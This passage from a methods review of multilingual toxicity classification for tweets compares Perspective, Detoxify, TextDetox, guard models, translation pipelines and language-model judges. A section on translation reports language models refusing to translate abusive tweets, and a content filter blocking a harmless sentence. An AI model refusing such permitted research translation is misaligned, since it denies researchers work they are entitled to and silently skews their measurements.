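Retraining Perspective also changed comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had tested 37 models and stored each one's Perspective scores from the time of its test. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text in April 2023, about six months after HELM launched. The share of toxic output changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model's rank also depends on the other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic),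 although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded language change and a model that isn't updated gets worse at recognising them. However, users couldn't choose to stay on an old version or find out which one they were using. Jigsaw ran an announcement list but said it could not cover every update, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the largest shifts.

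They advise researchers to record the date of scoring and to rescore old text before comparing it with new text. For benchmarks that keep growing, they suggest a control set, a fixed group of texts that the service scores again with every new batch. The same method suits a long-running study of tweets. If the scores of a few hundred control tweets change, the model has changed, and the researcher must rescore everything collected so far.

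### What remains of Perspective

Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and released the results. The archive has scores for 5.9 million text snippets on six labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. They scored the text between May 22 and August 28, 2026, and stored the time of each query because Perspective has no public version number. About 4% of the records have no score, mostly because they are in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish.

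The archive contains record identifiers and scores but no text. A user has to get the text from the original dataset and match it to the scores, and some posts may have been deleted.

The archive's main use is to show how a replacement differs from Perspective. For example, a researcher can run a new classifier on the archive's Spanish texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. Most of the archive's datasets also have human labels, which can help determine which score is right. The archive also includes RealToxicityPrompts, so that dataset's text now has Perspective scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026.

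The archive can't be used to fix an old time series, because it covers only the version of Perspective running in the summer of 2026. If a study measured toxicity with Perspective from 2019 to 2025, its scores came from a succession of unknown versions. It is better to run the new classifier on all the tweets, old and new. Researchers who still have access can also score their whole collection with Perspective in a single run before December 31 and keep the scores.

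### Detoxify's multilingual model

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download its weights, and its developers can't change a downloaded copy. Unitary's copy on Hugging Face, *multilingual-toxic-xlm-roberta* (2020), is licensed under Apache 2.0, which allows researchers to publish the weights alongside their results.

Two studies that both report using "Detoxify multilingual" could get different scores for the same tweet, because the name is not precise enough to identify a model. In October 2021, Hanu and Thewlis replaced the weights behind it, raising the AUC on the Kaggle test from 0.897 to 0.921. They also standardised the label names across their models, so "identity_hate" in the original model became "identity_attack". An older description on Hugging Face gives a third AUC, 0.917, which Laura Hanu measured on the competition's validation set and describes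 as not directly comparable. The description also includes a warning that scores on Hugging Face do not match those from the Detoxify library.

The current weights seem not to have changed since then. The project's news page lists no later update to them, and its October 2026 release adapted the software to newer versions of Python and PyTorch.

The model's training data began as English comments on Wikipedia and news sites, taken from Jigsaw's first two competitions. The comments were machine-translated into French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian, and each translation kept the label annotators had given the English original. This saves a great deal of annotation, but a label can be wrong for the translated text. If the translation replaces a crude insult with a mild one, the model learns that the mild word is obscene. The training data also contains few insults that exist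 only in Turkish, because translating English comments rarely produces them.

Dan and colleagues confirm that the AUC of 0.921 covers only overall toxicity in the six languages other than English. Detoxify's documentation gives no accuracy for the narrower labels outside English.

In English, classifiers have predicted the narrower labels well on text like their training data. Detoxify's original model averages an AUC of 0.986 over its six labels. Desert Ant Labs' *Toxic*, the documentation of a competing classifier, reports that Detoxify's "unbiased" English model reached an AUC of 0.989 for hate and 0.978 for abusive language on news-site comments.

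Desert Ant Labs also ran the nearest thing to a label-by-label test of the multilingual model in another language. On 420 German texts, Detoxify had an AUC of 0.59 for hate and 0.50, no better than guessing, for abuse. This is weak evidence about the languages Detoxify supports, because German isn't one of them. The test also comes from a competitor that had trained its own model on the rest of the same German dataset. It does show that Detoxify will return scores for a language it doesn't support without warning the user.

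Using any of the narrower labels in a language other than English first requires a hand-labelled sample in that language. The overall toxicity score is better supported.

*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of what platforms lose by removing toxic posts, scored tweets with several tools and found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify. Detoxify is thus a fairly close substitute for Perspective's toxicity score on tweets. But both tools were trained on comments that Jigsaw collected, so they probably share many errors, and their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

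### The other tools

Detoxify covers only six of Perspective's 18 languages, plus Turkish. A project that used Perspective for German, Arabic or Hindi needs a different classifier. The table compares the main options.

| Tool | Languages | Labels | Openness | Version control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify multilingual | 7 | Toxicity and six narrower labels | Open weights | Stable once downloaded, but one name has covered different weights | Correlates 0.85 with Perspective on tweets |
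| TextDetox classifier | 15 | Toxic or not | Open weights | Stable once downloaded; "v2" in the name | F1 from 0.56 to 0.97, depending on language; no separate figure for tweets |
| Single-language classifiers | 1 each, including Spanish, German, Russian and Amharic | Usually one score, for toxicity or hate | Open weights | Stable once downloaded | Varies; the Spanish one learned from politicians' tweets |
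| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 40 in OpenAI's own 2024 tests | 13 categories, including hate and harassment but not obscenity | Closed | The model can change behind the same name | Correlates 0.72 with Perspective on tweets |
| PolyGuard | 17 | Harmful or not, with a safety category | Open weights | Stable once downloaded | Tested mainly on chatbot conversations |
| Qwen3Guard | 119, including dialects | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a safety category | Open weights | Stable once downloaded | Smallest version did moderately on Multilingual HateCheck, which uses invented sentences |

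TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025) is the obvious candidate for languages that Detoxify doesn't cover. Its developers fine-tuned the larger version of XLM-RoBERTa and report F1 for each language. It scores 0.97 for Hindi and 0.92 for French, but only 0.73 for German, 0.66 for Arabic, 0.61 for Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) and 0.56 for Amharic. Italian scores just 0.59 even though XLM-RoBERTa was pretrained on plenty of Italian text, so the test data may be partly responsible. The classifier gives only one score, so it can't separate swearing from insults or hate.

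Single-language classifiers are most useful when their training data resemble the tweets. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a comparison by researchers at Meta and two universities, looked at seven languages that had a classifier trained on the same kind of text as the test data. In four of them, that classifier beat the best method that translated the text into English first. But each classifier learned its own definition of toxicity. The German one trained on several collections of comments and the Spanish one on tweets by politicians, so a difference between their counts may reflect the training data rather than a difference between the two countries.

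OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and easy to use, as Perspective was, and Hartmann and colleagues object to it for that reason. Users call a model named "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change which model that name refers to. The endpoint has no general toxicity score, so *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* used the endpoint's highest category score. Some of the categories, such as self-harm, have little to do with rudeness, which may partly explain the lower correlation with Perspective.

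### Guard models and their settings

Companies developed guard models mainly to screen what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply. Some, such as Llama Guard, take a written policy along with the text, so a researcher can supply a definition of hate speech instead of accepting Jigsaw's. This helps because the standard labels fit many research questions poorly, but the results then depend partly on how the policy is worded.

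The wording of the policy given to a guard model can change its score. Desert Ant Labs tested several guard models on Multilingual HateCheck in German, French, Dutch, Portuguese, Spanish, Italian and Polish, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless sentences. Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, scored 0.786 with the best of four policy wordings. In English and German, the other three wordings lowered its score by 2.0 to 3.9 points out of 100.

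Qwen3Guard raises a similar problem because it can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Its smallest version did so for 19% to 34% of the sentences, depending on the language. It scored 0.652 across the seven languages when only "unsafe" counted as hateful, and 0.563 when "controversial" counted too. Readers of a paper that states only "we used Qwen3Guard" cannot tell whether "controversial" texts were counted as hateful.

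Many people run compressed versions of these models to save memory, which also changes the results. Compression lowered Qwen3Guard's score from 0.652 to 0.622 and Llama Guard's from 0.649 to 0.633.

Detoxify's multilingual model scored 0.487 on the same sentences, well below the guard models. It was not trained on German, Dutch or Polish, and Jigsaw's labels were not designed around hate speech. Desert Ant Labs ranks its own classifier first, at 0.847, but the company had generated training sentences to match HateCheck's categories, which explains part of the lead. In English, Gemma 4 12B, a general language model given only a prompt, scored highest at 0.958. Language-model judges are therefore a serious alternative to every tool in the table.

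Hartmann and colleagues argue that no existing classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear account of what it measures and where it fails. For new projects, they recommend open-weight models with clear versions, along with human labels wherever possible. For tweets in several languages, this suggests using Detoxify to measure overall toxicity in the seven languages it supports, and TextDetox for other languages where its F1 is high. For hate speech, a guard model or a language-model judge is the better candidate. OpenAI's endpoint is useful as a second check, but a study that depends on it may become as hard to repeat as one that used Perspective.

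### What to record

Open weights make a study repeatable only if readers know exactly which weights and settings it used. Instructions for retraining the model are not enough. Desert Ant Labs trained its classifier three times with the same recipe and got scores of 0.822, 0.832 and 0.847.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Software and version | Detoxify 0.5.4 |
| Exact weights | Multilingual weights of October 2021, with the file's checksum |
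| Date of scoring | December 7–9, 2026 |
| Label and threshold | Toxicity, above 0.5 |
| Preparation of the text | Links removed, emoji kept |
| Language setting | None sent; the model reads the text without a language tag |
| Policy or prompt, for a guard model or judge | Full wording, in an appendix |
| Treatment of unclear verdicts | "Controversial" counted as harmless |
| Compression | None |

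A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. A reader can use it to check whether a downloaded model is the one the study used, since the developers may have released new weights under the same name.

For closed services, the scoring date is the closest thing to a version number, so researchers should record it with each score, as in the Perspective archive. Otherwise, a project that takes months to score its tweets may mix two versions without anyone noticing.

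The researcher should also save the raw score for every label, with the tweet's identifier. Storing only "toxic" or "not toxic" makes it impossible to try another threshold later, and if the classifier is a closed service, the researcher may not be able to get the scores again.

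## Preparing tweets: language sorting, mixed languages and missing context

Researchers usually discard some tweets, edit the rest and sort them by language before running a classifier. Papers tend to cover these steps in a sentence or two, although each step can change the final count.

### Cleaning the text

If 5,000 people retweet one insult, a collection that includes retweets contains it 5,000 times. Tonneau and colleagues dropped retweets to focus on original content. This suits any study of what people write, but a study of what people see should keep retweets. Researchers then only need to score the original tweet and give every copy the same score.

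Researchers often replace usernames with a fixed word such as "@USER". *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (2025), a study of how people mix languages, also merges consecutive mentions into one. Masking protects the people mentioned and stops a joke name such as "@stupid_fat_cat" from raising the toxicity score of a friendly reply.

Links are usually safe to remove. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) removed links and hashtags because they can cause errors or wrong scores in Perspective. Some tweets then have no text left, which was the main reason for missing Perspective scores in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*. Counting missing scores as zero lowers the measured toxic share. If 50 of 1,000 tweets are toxic and 100 have no text, the toxic share is 5% of all tweets but 5.6% of those with a score.

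Hashtags and emoji are riskier to delete because they may carry the abuse. Without its hashtag, "Lovely morning in town #DeportThemAll" looks harmless. A racist reply to a photo of a Black footballer may consist only of a monkey emoji. Removing just the # sign and splitting the hashtag into words keeps its meaning.

Cleaning that helps when comparing vocabulary between countries can make tweets harder to score for toxicity. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) removed numbers and special characters and reduced words to their dictionary forms. If applied before scoring, these steps would turn "1diot" into "diot" and "@ss" into "ss", hiding insults that a classifier might have recognised.

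*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) describes a typical way to prepare Reddit comments. Links, hashtags and emoji were removed, along with comments that contained only punctuation or that the program langdetect did not identify as English. This left 10,845 of 11,875 comments. With figures like these, it matters how many comments the language filter removed, because that filter makes the most mistakes.

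### Why short tweets get the wrong language

Researchers need to know each tweet's language to choose the right classifier, exclude tweets in languages it doesn't support and report results by language.

Many language identifiers build on fastText, a text classifier. It represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the word and its fragments of up to six characters. It averages these lists, compares the average with a stored list for each language and converts the results to probabilities that add up to 1. Because of the averaging, one misleading word can change which language is identified in a four-word tweet, though it would hardly affect the average in a long sentence.

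Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, found that GlotLID, an identifier for more than 2,000 languages, gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian, the language it also ranked first for "same" and "lady". Adding single words to the training data of a similar identifier raised the average for single words to 0.50.

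Informal writing makes the problem worse. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight language identifiers on several kinds of text. GlotLID's F1 score fell from 93.3 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences to 71.8 on tweets, and ConLID, another recent identifier, fell from 94.1 to 59.2. The tweets covered 8 languages and the translations 201, so the two tests are not strictly comparable. An older program, langid.py, did best on tweets with 77.4, which may be partly because it chooses among 97 languages and so has fewer wrong answers available. For the same reason, it is sensible to limit an identifier to the languages a collection is likely to contain.

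Even a low error rate in language identification can distort the results for a small language. Suppose a collection has 900,000 English tweets and 5,000 Norwegian ones, and the identifier labels 1% of the English tweets as Norwegian. The "Norwegian" set then includes 9,000 English tweets, so a toxicity rate calculated from it mostly reflects English. Short and slangy tweets are the most likely to be mislabeled, so those 9,000 are also unrepresentative of the English tweets.

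### Dialects that disappear from the sample

Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, showed that a language filter can also remove one group's tweets more often than another's. They used a statistical model that linked words in tweets to the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods the tweets came from, and picked 10,000 tweets strongly associated with African Americans and 10,000 with white Americans. Nearly all were in English. The table gives the percentage that Twitter's language identifier recognised as English.

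| Words in the tweet | African-American-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| 6 to 10 | 87.5 | 91.5 |
| 11 to 15 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| More than 15 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

The gap is largest for the shortest tweets, which made up 41.7% of the African-American-aligned tweets in the full collection. Among these short tweets, keeping only those labelled English would under-represent African-American-aligned writing by 27% relative to white-aligned writing (1 − 54.0/73.7). The other identifiers had gaps too, and langid.py classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

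The tweets date from 2013, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to how current language identifiers perform. Language filtering can still affect toxicity counts, because if a filter removes many of a group's short tweets, the remaining ones are a poor sample of how that group writes. This matters especially for African American English, which toxicity classifiers also tend to score higher.

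### Hindi in Latin letters

Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters and mix it with English, as in "yaar, traffic was so bad, main late ho gaya" ("man, traffic was so bad, I was late"). The word "main" looks English but is Hindi for "I". Romanised Hindi also has no standard spelling, so "bahut" ("very") can appear as "bahot", "bohot" or "bhot".

An identifier that must choose one language could label this tweet as English, Hindi or another language, and the choice affects the tweet's score. TextDetox's classifier is much less accurate on mixed Hindi and English than on Hindi alone, so its accuracy on Hindi is not a reliable estimate of how well it handles such a tweet.

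Using the identifier's two most likely languages barely helps to detect mixed-language text. When Ojo and colleagues tried this on English–Hindi texts, every identifier returned both languages for less than 1% of them. The best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. Most identifiers learn to pick a single language, and their second choice is often a language related to the first, such as Dutch for an English text.

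Language labels supplied by the platform are also unreliable. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* used tweets that mixed English with another language, and Twitter had misidentified that other language in many of them. The study ran a second language identifier on only the non-English words and discarded tweets where the result differed from Twitter's label.

Radoła and colleagues made more progress by modifying MaskLID, a method that finds a text's main language, removes the words that fit it and identifies the language of what remains. MaskLID often removes too many words in the first round, leaving too few to identify the second language. The modified version instead considers all the words together and searches for the assignment of words to languages with the highest total score. It subtracts a penalty for each language used, so that one stray word does not count as a second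 language. Combined with the identifier trained on single words, it found exactly the right languages in 54% of mixed texts, up from 29%, and in 88% of single-language texts, up from 80%.

The method still gets nearly half of the mixed texts wrong, and the test excluded texts under 20 characters. It is also slow, taking 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer. At that rate, a million tweets would take about three and a half days.

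### How classifiers score mixed-language abuse

Ghosh and colleagues report that Perspective scored "Madarchod, let it go!" 0.10 but scored the same sentence with the English equivalent of the Hindi insult, "Motherfucker, let it go!", 0.97. Perspective also missed "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists. It scored a sentence with that word 0.18 and the same sentence with "prostitutes in the press" 0.71.

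These examples came from a larger search by Ghosh and colleagues, who took 73 million tweets from seven countries. For each country, they found words that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic, put them into 33 template sentences, and asked people there to rate the words. Raters in India found words that raised the scores, such as "muslim" and "feminist", no more offensive than words that barely changed them. The model therefore gave higher scores to sentences with harmless words while missing local insults.

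That test predates Perspective's 2022 model, but newer work has found the same kind of gap in Detoxify. In *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran three tools on two collections of Hindi–English texts: an English Detoxify model, a model for abuse in Indian languages, and a list of slurs and threatening patterns. The first two columns give the percentage of abusive texts that each tool flagged, and the last gives the percentage of harmless texts it flagged.

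| Tool | Abuse with English profanity | Abuse with romanised slurs | Harmless slang or quoted abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 98.5 | 6.7 | 62.8 |
| Indian-language model | 48.8 | 12.6 | 44.7 |
| Word and pattern list | 5.6 | 54.4 | 5.5 |

Suppose two groups each post 1,000 abusive tweets, one swearing in English and the other using Hindi slurs. At these rates, Detoxify would flag 985 tweets from the first group and 67 from the second. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the second group was far less abusive.

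The plain list did best on romanised slurs, although it can find only the spellings it contains. It also flagged every violent threat in the test, which suggests that similar patterns may have helped to select the examples, so its results may overstate how well it works. Still, a list written by native speakers is an easy way to check what a classifier misses.

Mixing languages can also push scores up. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, trained multilingual BERT on English and compared its decisions on 3,017 English texts and computer-generated Tamil–English versions of them. The system allowed texts with hate scores below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80, and sent the rest to a human reviewer. Mixing the languages changed the decision for 26.5% of the texts. The share sent for review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and the share of harmless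 texts flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. The share of hateful texts allowed fell from 4.0% to 1.1%.

The two studies are compatible, because an English model can miss a slur it has never learned and can also become less confident that an English sentence is harmless when unfamiliar words surround it. The Tamil–English result is weaker evidence about real tweets, because a program wrote the mixed versions and the researchers discarded about a quarter of them as faulty. But mixed-language text remains difficult even for recent guard models, and systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested in 2026 performed near chance on romanised Hindi.

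### Unusual spelling and character-level models

Part of the difficulty arises when text is split into pieces, before the model processes it. A model with a fixed list of word pieces may have "bahut" as a single piece but have to split the variant spelling "bohot" into "bo" and "hot". It must then map these fragments, one of which is an English word, to the same meaning as "bahut". Deliberate misspellings cause the same problem, and Dan and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to models that read characters or bytes.

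The character-level Perspective model did well on romanised Hindi. Lees and colleagues report an AUC of 0.954 for its smaller version and 0.968 for the larger, compared with 0.832 for a version of multilingual BERT whose vocabulary they had built from online comments. However, mT5, a multilingual model that uses word pieces, reached 0.962 and 0.967 in its two sizes, so character-level input was not essential. The pretraining text may matter as much as how a model splits words.

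Character-level models also need more computation. A Devanagari letter takes three bytes, so a byte-level model has to process far more units than one that reads whole words. Lees and colleagues shortened the sequence inside their model so that the model would be fast enough for a public service.

Researchers should leave odd spellings alone unless a test on labelled tweets shows that correcting them helps. An English spelling corrector could turn romanised Hindi into unrelated English words.

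### Replies without their conversation

Suppose someone tweets "A Syrian family has moved in next door" and another user replies "Time to call pest control". The reply is hateful, but only because of the tweet before it. If the first tweet had been about cockroaches in the kitchen, the same reply would be ordinary advice. A classifier given only the reply must score it the same in both cases.

Missing context can also make a reply look worse than it is. Tonneau and colleagues examined tweets that annotators had labelled neutral but models had scored as very hateful. Many were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation, such as "@USER illegal migrants, they say it themselves". The writer might be attacking migrants or reporting what someone else had called them. Human labels have the same weakness if annotators see only the reply.

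Sometimes even the previous message doesn't give enough context. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult to a child but innocent from a sibling planning a surprise. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to accept information about the speaker, the target and the conversation, and to flag when it is missing.

Joining a reply to the previous tweet is a poor way to give an ordinary classifier context, because the classifier returns one score for the combined text and may flag a polite reply for the insult it answers. It is better to score each tweet alone, mark which ones are replies and show annotators the conversation when they check a sample.

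### Long and joined texts

Joining tweets can also exceed an input limit. Perspective ignored everything after the first 501 characters, which is less than two full-length tweets of 280 characters each.

*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) describes combining each user's text to get a toxicity value for that user. If a researcher sends such combined text to Perspective in one piece, a user with 200 tweets gets a score based on the first few, so reordering the tweets could change the result. Scoring each tweet separately and averaging the scores avoids this, and long posts can be split at sentence boundaries.

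The results also depend on how the researcher combines the scores. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* scored comments individually, then recorded whether each thread had any flagged comments and how many. Longer threads are more likely to have at least one. With a false-positive rate of 4.4%, a thread of 20 harmless comments has a 59% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. The number of flags should therefore appear next to the number of comments.

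### Checklist before scoring

- Drop retweets if the study is about what people write, and drop tweets with no text left after cleaning. Do not count them as harmless.
- Keep emoji, odd spellings and the words in hashtags. Mask usernames and remove links.
- Put mixed-language and romanised tweets in their own group and score them separately. Do the same with tweets of five words or fewer, whose language labels are unreliable.
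- Mark replies, and split posts that exceed the classifier's input limit.
- Read a sample of the tweets that the language filter rejected, including some from each dialect group the study covers.
- Report the number of tweets before and after each step, the number in each language group, the number with no clear language and the number without a score.

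## Classifying directly, translating first or asking a language model

Once the tweets are clean and sorted by language, a researcher can score the ones that aren't in English in three ways.

| Route | Steps | Needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct classification | A classifier scores the original tweet | A classifier that covers the language, ideally trained on similar text | Misses local swearing and slurs absent from its training data |
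| Translation first | A translation system turns the tweet into English, and an English classifier scores the result | Good translation from that language, and time to run two models | Swearing gets softer or disappears; some systems refuse to translate abuse |
| Language-model judge | A general language model or guard model reads the tweet with a written instruction and gives a verdict | A model that reads the language well, and a clear definition | Verdicts depend on the wording and get worse in languages the model knows poorly |

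Translating text into English before scoring it is attractive because, as Dan and colleagues point out, English classifiers are the most mature. Detoxify's developers took the reverse approach and translated the training comments. A language model used as a judge needs no training data, but it often returns only "toxic" or "not toxic", which leaves no threshold to adjust.

### Translation against direct classification

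*Translate, then Detect* compared all three routes on ten collections of human-labelled text in 17 languages. The researchers combined five translation systems with nine toxicity detectors (eight classifiers and one language-model judge) to make 27 pipelines. The translation systems were NLLB, a model built only to translate, and four language models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of Llama fine-tuned for translation.

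For each language, they compared the AUC of the best translation pipeline with that of the best direct classifier. They called a direct classifier matched if it was trained on data from the same source as the test data, and unmatched if it wasn't. The second column below gives the number of documents in FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages, as a rough measure of how much text exists in the language.

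| Language | Web documents (millions) | Matched classifier | Unmatched classifier | Translation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
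| Arabic | 57.8 | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 35.9 | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Amharic | 0.3 | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |

Translation beat the unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages, by as much as 0.21 in Turkish and Ukrainian. It beat the matched classifiers in three of seven languages (Amharic, Turkish and German) and tied with them to two decimal places in French and Italian.

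The Portuguese result matters most for anyone planning to run Detoxify on tweets, because the test set consists of Brazilian social-media posts. The best direct classifier was Detoxify's multilingual model, which supports Portuguese but was trained on comments, and its AUC was 0.69. Translating the posts with GPT-4o and scoring them with Detoxify's original English model gave 0.79. The multilingual model did far better in Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish, but those test comments came from the same Jigsaw competition as its training data, so the four AUCs are a poor guide to its accuracy on tweets.

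### How much of the advantage is real

Comparing the best pipeline from each route favours the route with more pipelines. For Thai, the translation route could combine five translation systems with up to four English-capable classifiers, while only one of the eight classifiers supports Thai directly. The best of up to twenty results will tend to beat a single result even if the routes are equally good. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with one multilingual classifier for both routes, and translation still won in 12 of 16 languages. This supports the original finding, although translation kept some advantage because they still picked the best translation system for each language.

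A more serious problem is that both routes have an AUC below 0.5 in six languages: Hindi, Hebrew, Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada. In those languages, the classifiers ranked harmless texts above toxic ones slightly more often than the reverse. They include four of the 13 languages where translation scores higher, but an AUC of 0.45 against 0.42 is no reason to prefer either route. Five of the six share one source of test data, so the data or its labels may be at fault. Without the six, translation scores higher in nine of the remaining ten languages, which is a better record, but none of those ten is a language with little text.

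Arabic is the exception, but that test may have been unfair to translation, because the winning direct classifier, from TextDetox, may have trained on some of the test sentences. The comparison counts the classifier as unmatched. However, *Translate, then Detect* used L-HSAB for its Arabic test, and *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) lists L-HSAB as one source of TextDetox's Arabic sentences.

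*Translate, then Detect* also reports that translation helps more in languages with more text and better translation. This is plausible, since a classifier can't find an insult that the translator mistranslated. The evidence on the amount of text is weaker than it looks, however, because of the 12 languages analyzed, the six with the least text are also the six where neither route worked. The trend could reflect bad test data in those languages rather than a lack of text. Amharic has the least text of all, yet translation reached an AUC of 0.99 there, higher than in any other language. A result that good from an eight-billion-parameter translator needs checking before anyone relies on it.

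The test sets also define toxicity differently. The Amharic labels mark hate speech, whereas Dementieva and colleagues counted only vulgar or profane language as toxic when they built their TextDetox collection, which also supplied the Ukrainian test set. *Translate, then Detect* advises reading its results as general trends, not as claims about any one language.

All the tests used a single label, toxic or not. Nobody measured whether translation preserves the separate scores for obscenity, insult and identity attack, and there is good reason to think it affects them differently.

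### What translation does to swearing and slurs

A translator has to decide what to do with a swear word. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, list five things that can happen to informal language in translation:

- **Normalise:** the translation uses standard language, so "f*ck" becomes "fuck" and "u" becomes "you".
- **Copy:** the original stays as it is, as with an emoji.
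- **Transfer:** the translation uses an equivalent, such as a French swear word for an English one.
- **Omit:** the word disappears.
- **Censor:** a milder expression replaces it, so "fucked up" becomes "made a mistake".

All four sets of instructions for human translators in the study call for keeping open swearing, but language models sometimes censor it. Censoring changes the obscenity score most because that label depends on particular words. The translation "They made a mistake" is as critical as the original but contains no swearing, so a researcher who counts obscenity after translation may be measuring how the translator handles swearing rather than how often it appears in the original posts. An insult such as "you are a complete idiot" has close equivalents in many languages, so translation should preserve it better.

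Slurs are harder to translate because many have no English equivalent. A literal translation may be meaningless, and a general insult loses the reference to the group, which is what makes the tweet hateful. Translation systems can also introduce toxicity that the original lacked, as Dan and colleagues note.

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) used a language model to check social-media posts translated from English into Polish, about 200 from each of several collections. The model found no problem in 94.6% of the posts. The rest had softened tone, inconsistent slang or, less often, reversed meanings and untranslated passages. Three of the five lowest-scoring collections contained a lot of African American English and other dialect.

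Translation into English may be more or less accurate than translation into Polish, but even a fault rate of about 5% is large compared with the share of tweets in a rare category. Hateful tweets made up only 0.7% of the random sample in *HateDay*. If the faults fall mainly on abusive tweets, they could change a count of hate speech considerably even though the translations look excellent on average.

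Users can prompt a translation model to preserve profanity, slurs, emoji and capital letters, and Nishimwe and colleagues found that such instructions change the output.

### When the translator refuses

Developers train many language models to decline harmful requests, so a model may refuse to translate an insult. The researcher then gets an apology or an empty reply instead of a translation, and an English classifier will score the apology as harmless.

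Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tweets are toxic and the model refuses to translate 300 tweets, all of them toxic. Its refusal rate is only 3%, but the classifier can find at most 70% of the toxic tweets.

*Translate, then Detect* plots the refusal rates of Llama 3.1 8B but does not give exact figures, so the table shows the approximate upper end for each language group.

| Languages | Refusals, at most about |
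|---|---|
| Thai | 20% |
| Hindi, Spanish, French, Portuguese, German, Italian, Turkish, Russian | 5% |
| Hebrew, Ukrainian, Arabic, Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Amharic | 0.3% |

These differences would distort a comparison between countries. If the model refuses many abusive tweets in Thai and almost none in Ukrainian, Thai users will seem less abusive than they are. The rates also depend on how abusive each test set was, so they don't show how often the model would refuse ordinary tweets.

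A program detected the refusals, and people checked a sample. Every refusal it reported in Thai and German was real, but only 40% of those in Arabic were. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on translation examples reduced refusals in every language, and the fine-tuned model translated every text in the checked sample. Fine-tuning also raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text, but made detection worse in some languages with less text.

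Refusals were much rarer in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), where a translator's safety filter blocked only ten of 17,495 sentences, mostly for violent insults or sexual content mentioning minors. The 17,495 sentences were not selected for being abusive, so the filter might block a larger share of a hate speech collection.

Whether a translation triggers a content filter can also depend on the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that older models translated the harmless sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish without trouble, but that translating it into Czech triggered a content filter.

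Researchers should check the translations for refusals, empty replies and added comments before scoring them. They can send the affected tweets to a second translation system. If a tweet still isn't translated, they should record its score as missing rather than count the tweet as harmless.

### Language models as judges

*Translate, then Detect* used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to label tweets "toxic" or "not toxic", with neither term defined in the prompt. In six of seven languages with little available text, translating the tweets and running Detoxify's English model was more accurate than asking Llama. Translating first also improved Llama's accuracy in six of the seven.

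This is weak evidence against judges. The amount of text suggests that the seven languages include the six where even the best classifiers had an AUC below 0.5. The comparison used accuracy, the share of right answers, and a classifier that calls almost everything harmless scores high when most of the test texts are harmless. Higher accuracy in a language where classifiers rank texts no better than chance may therefore have little to do with recognising abuse.

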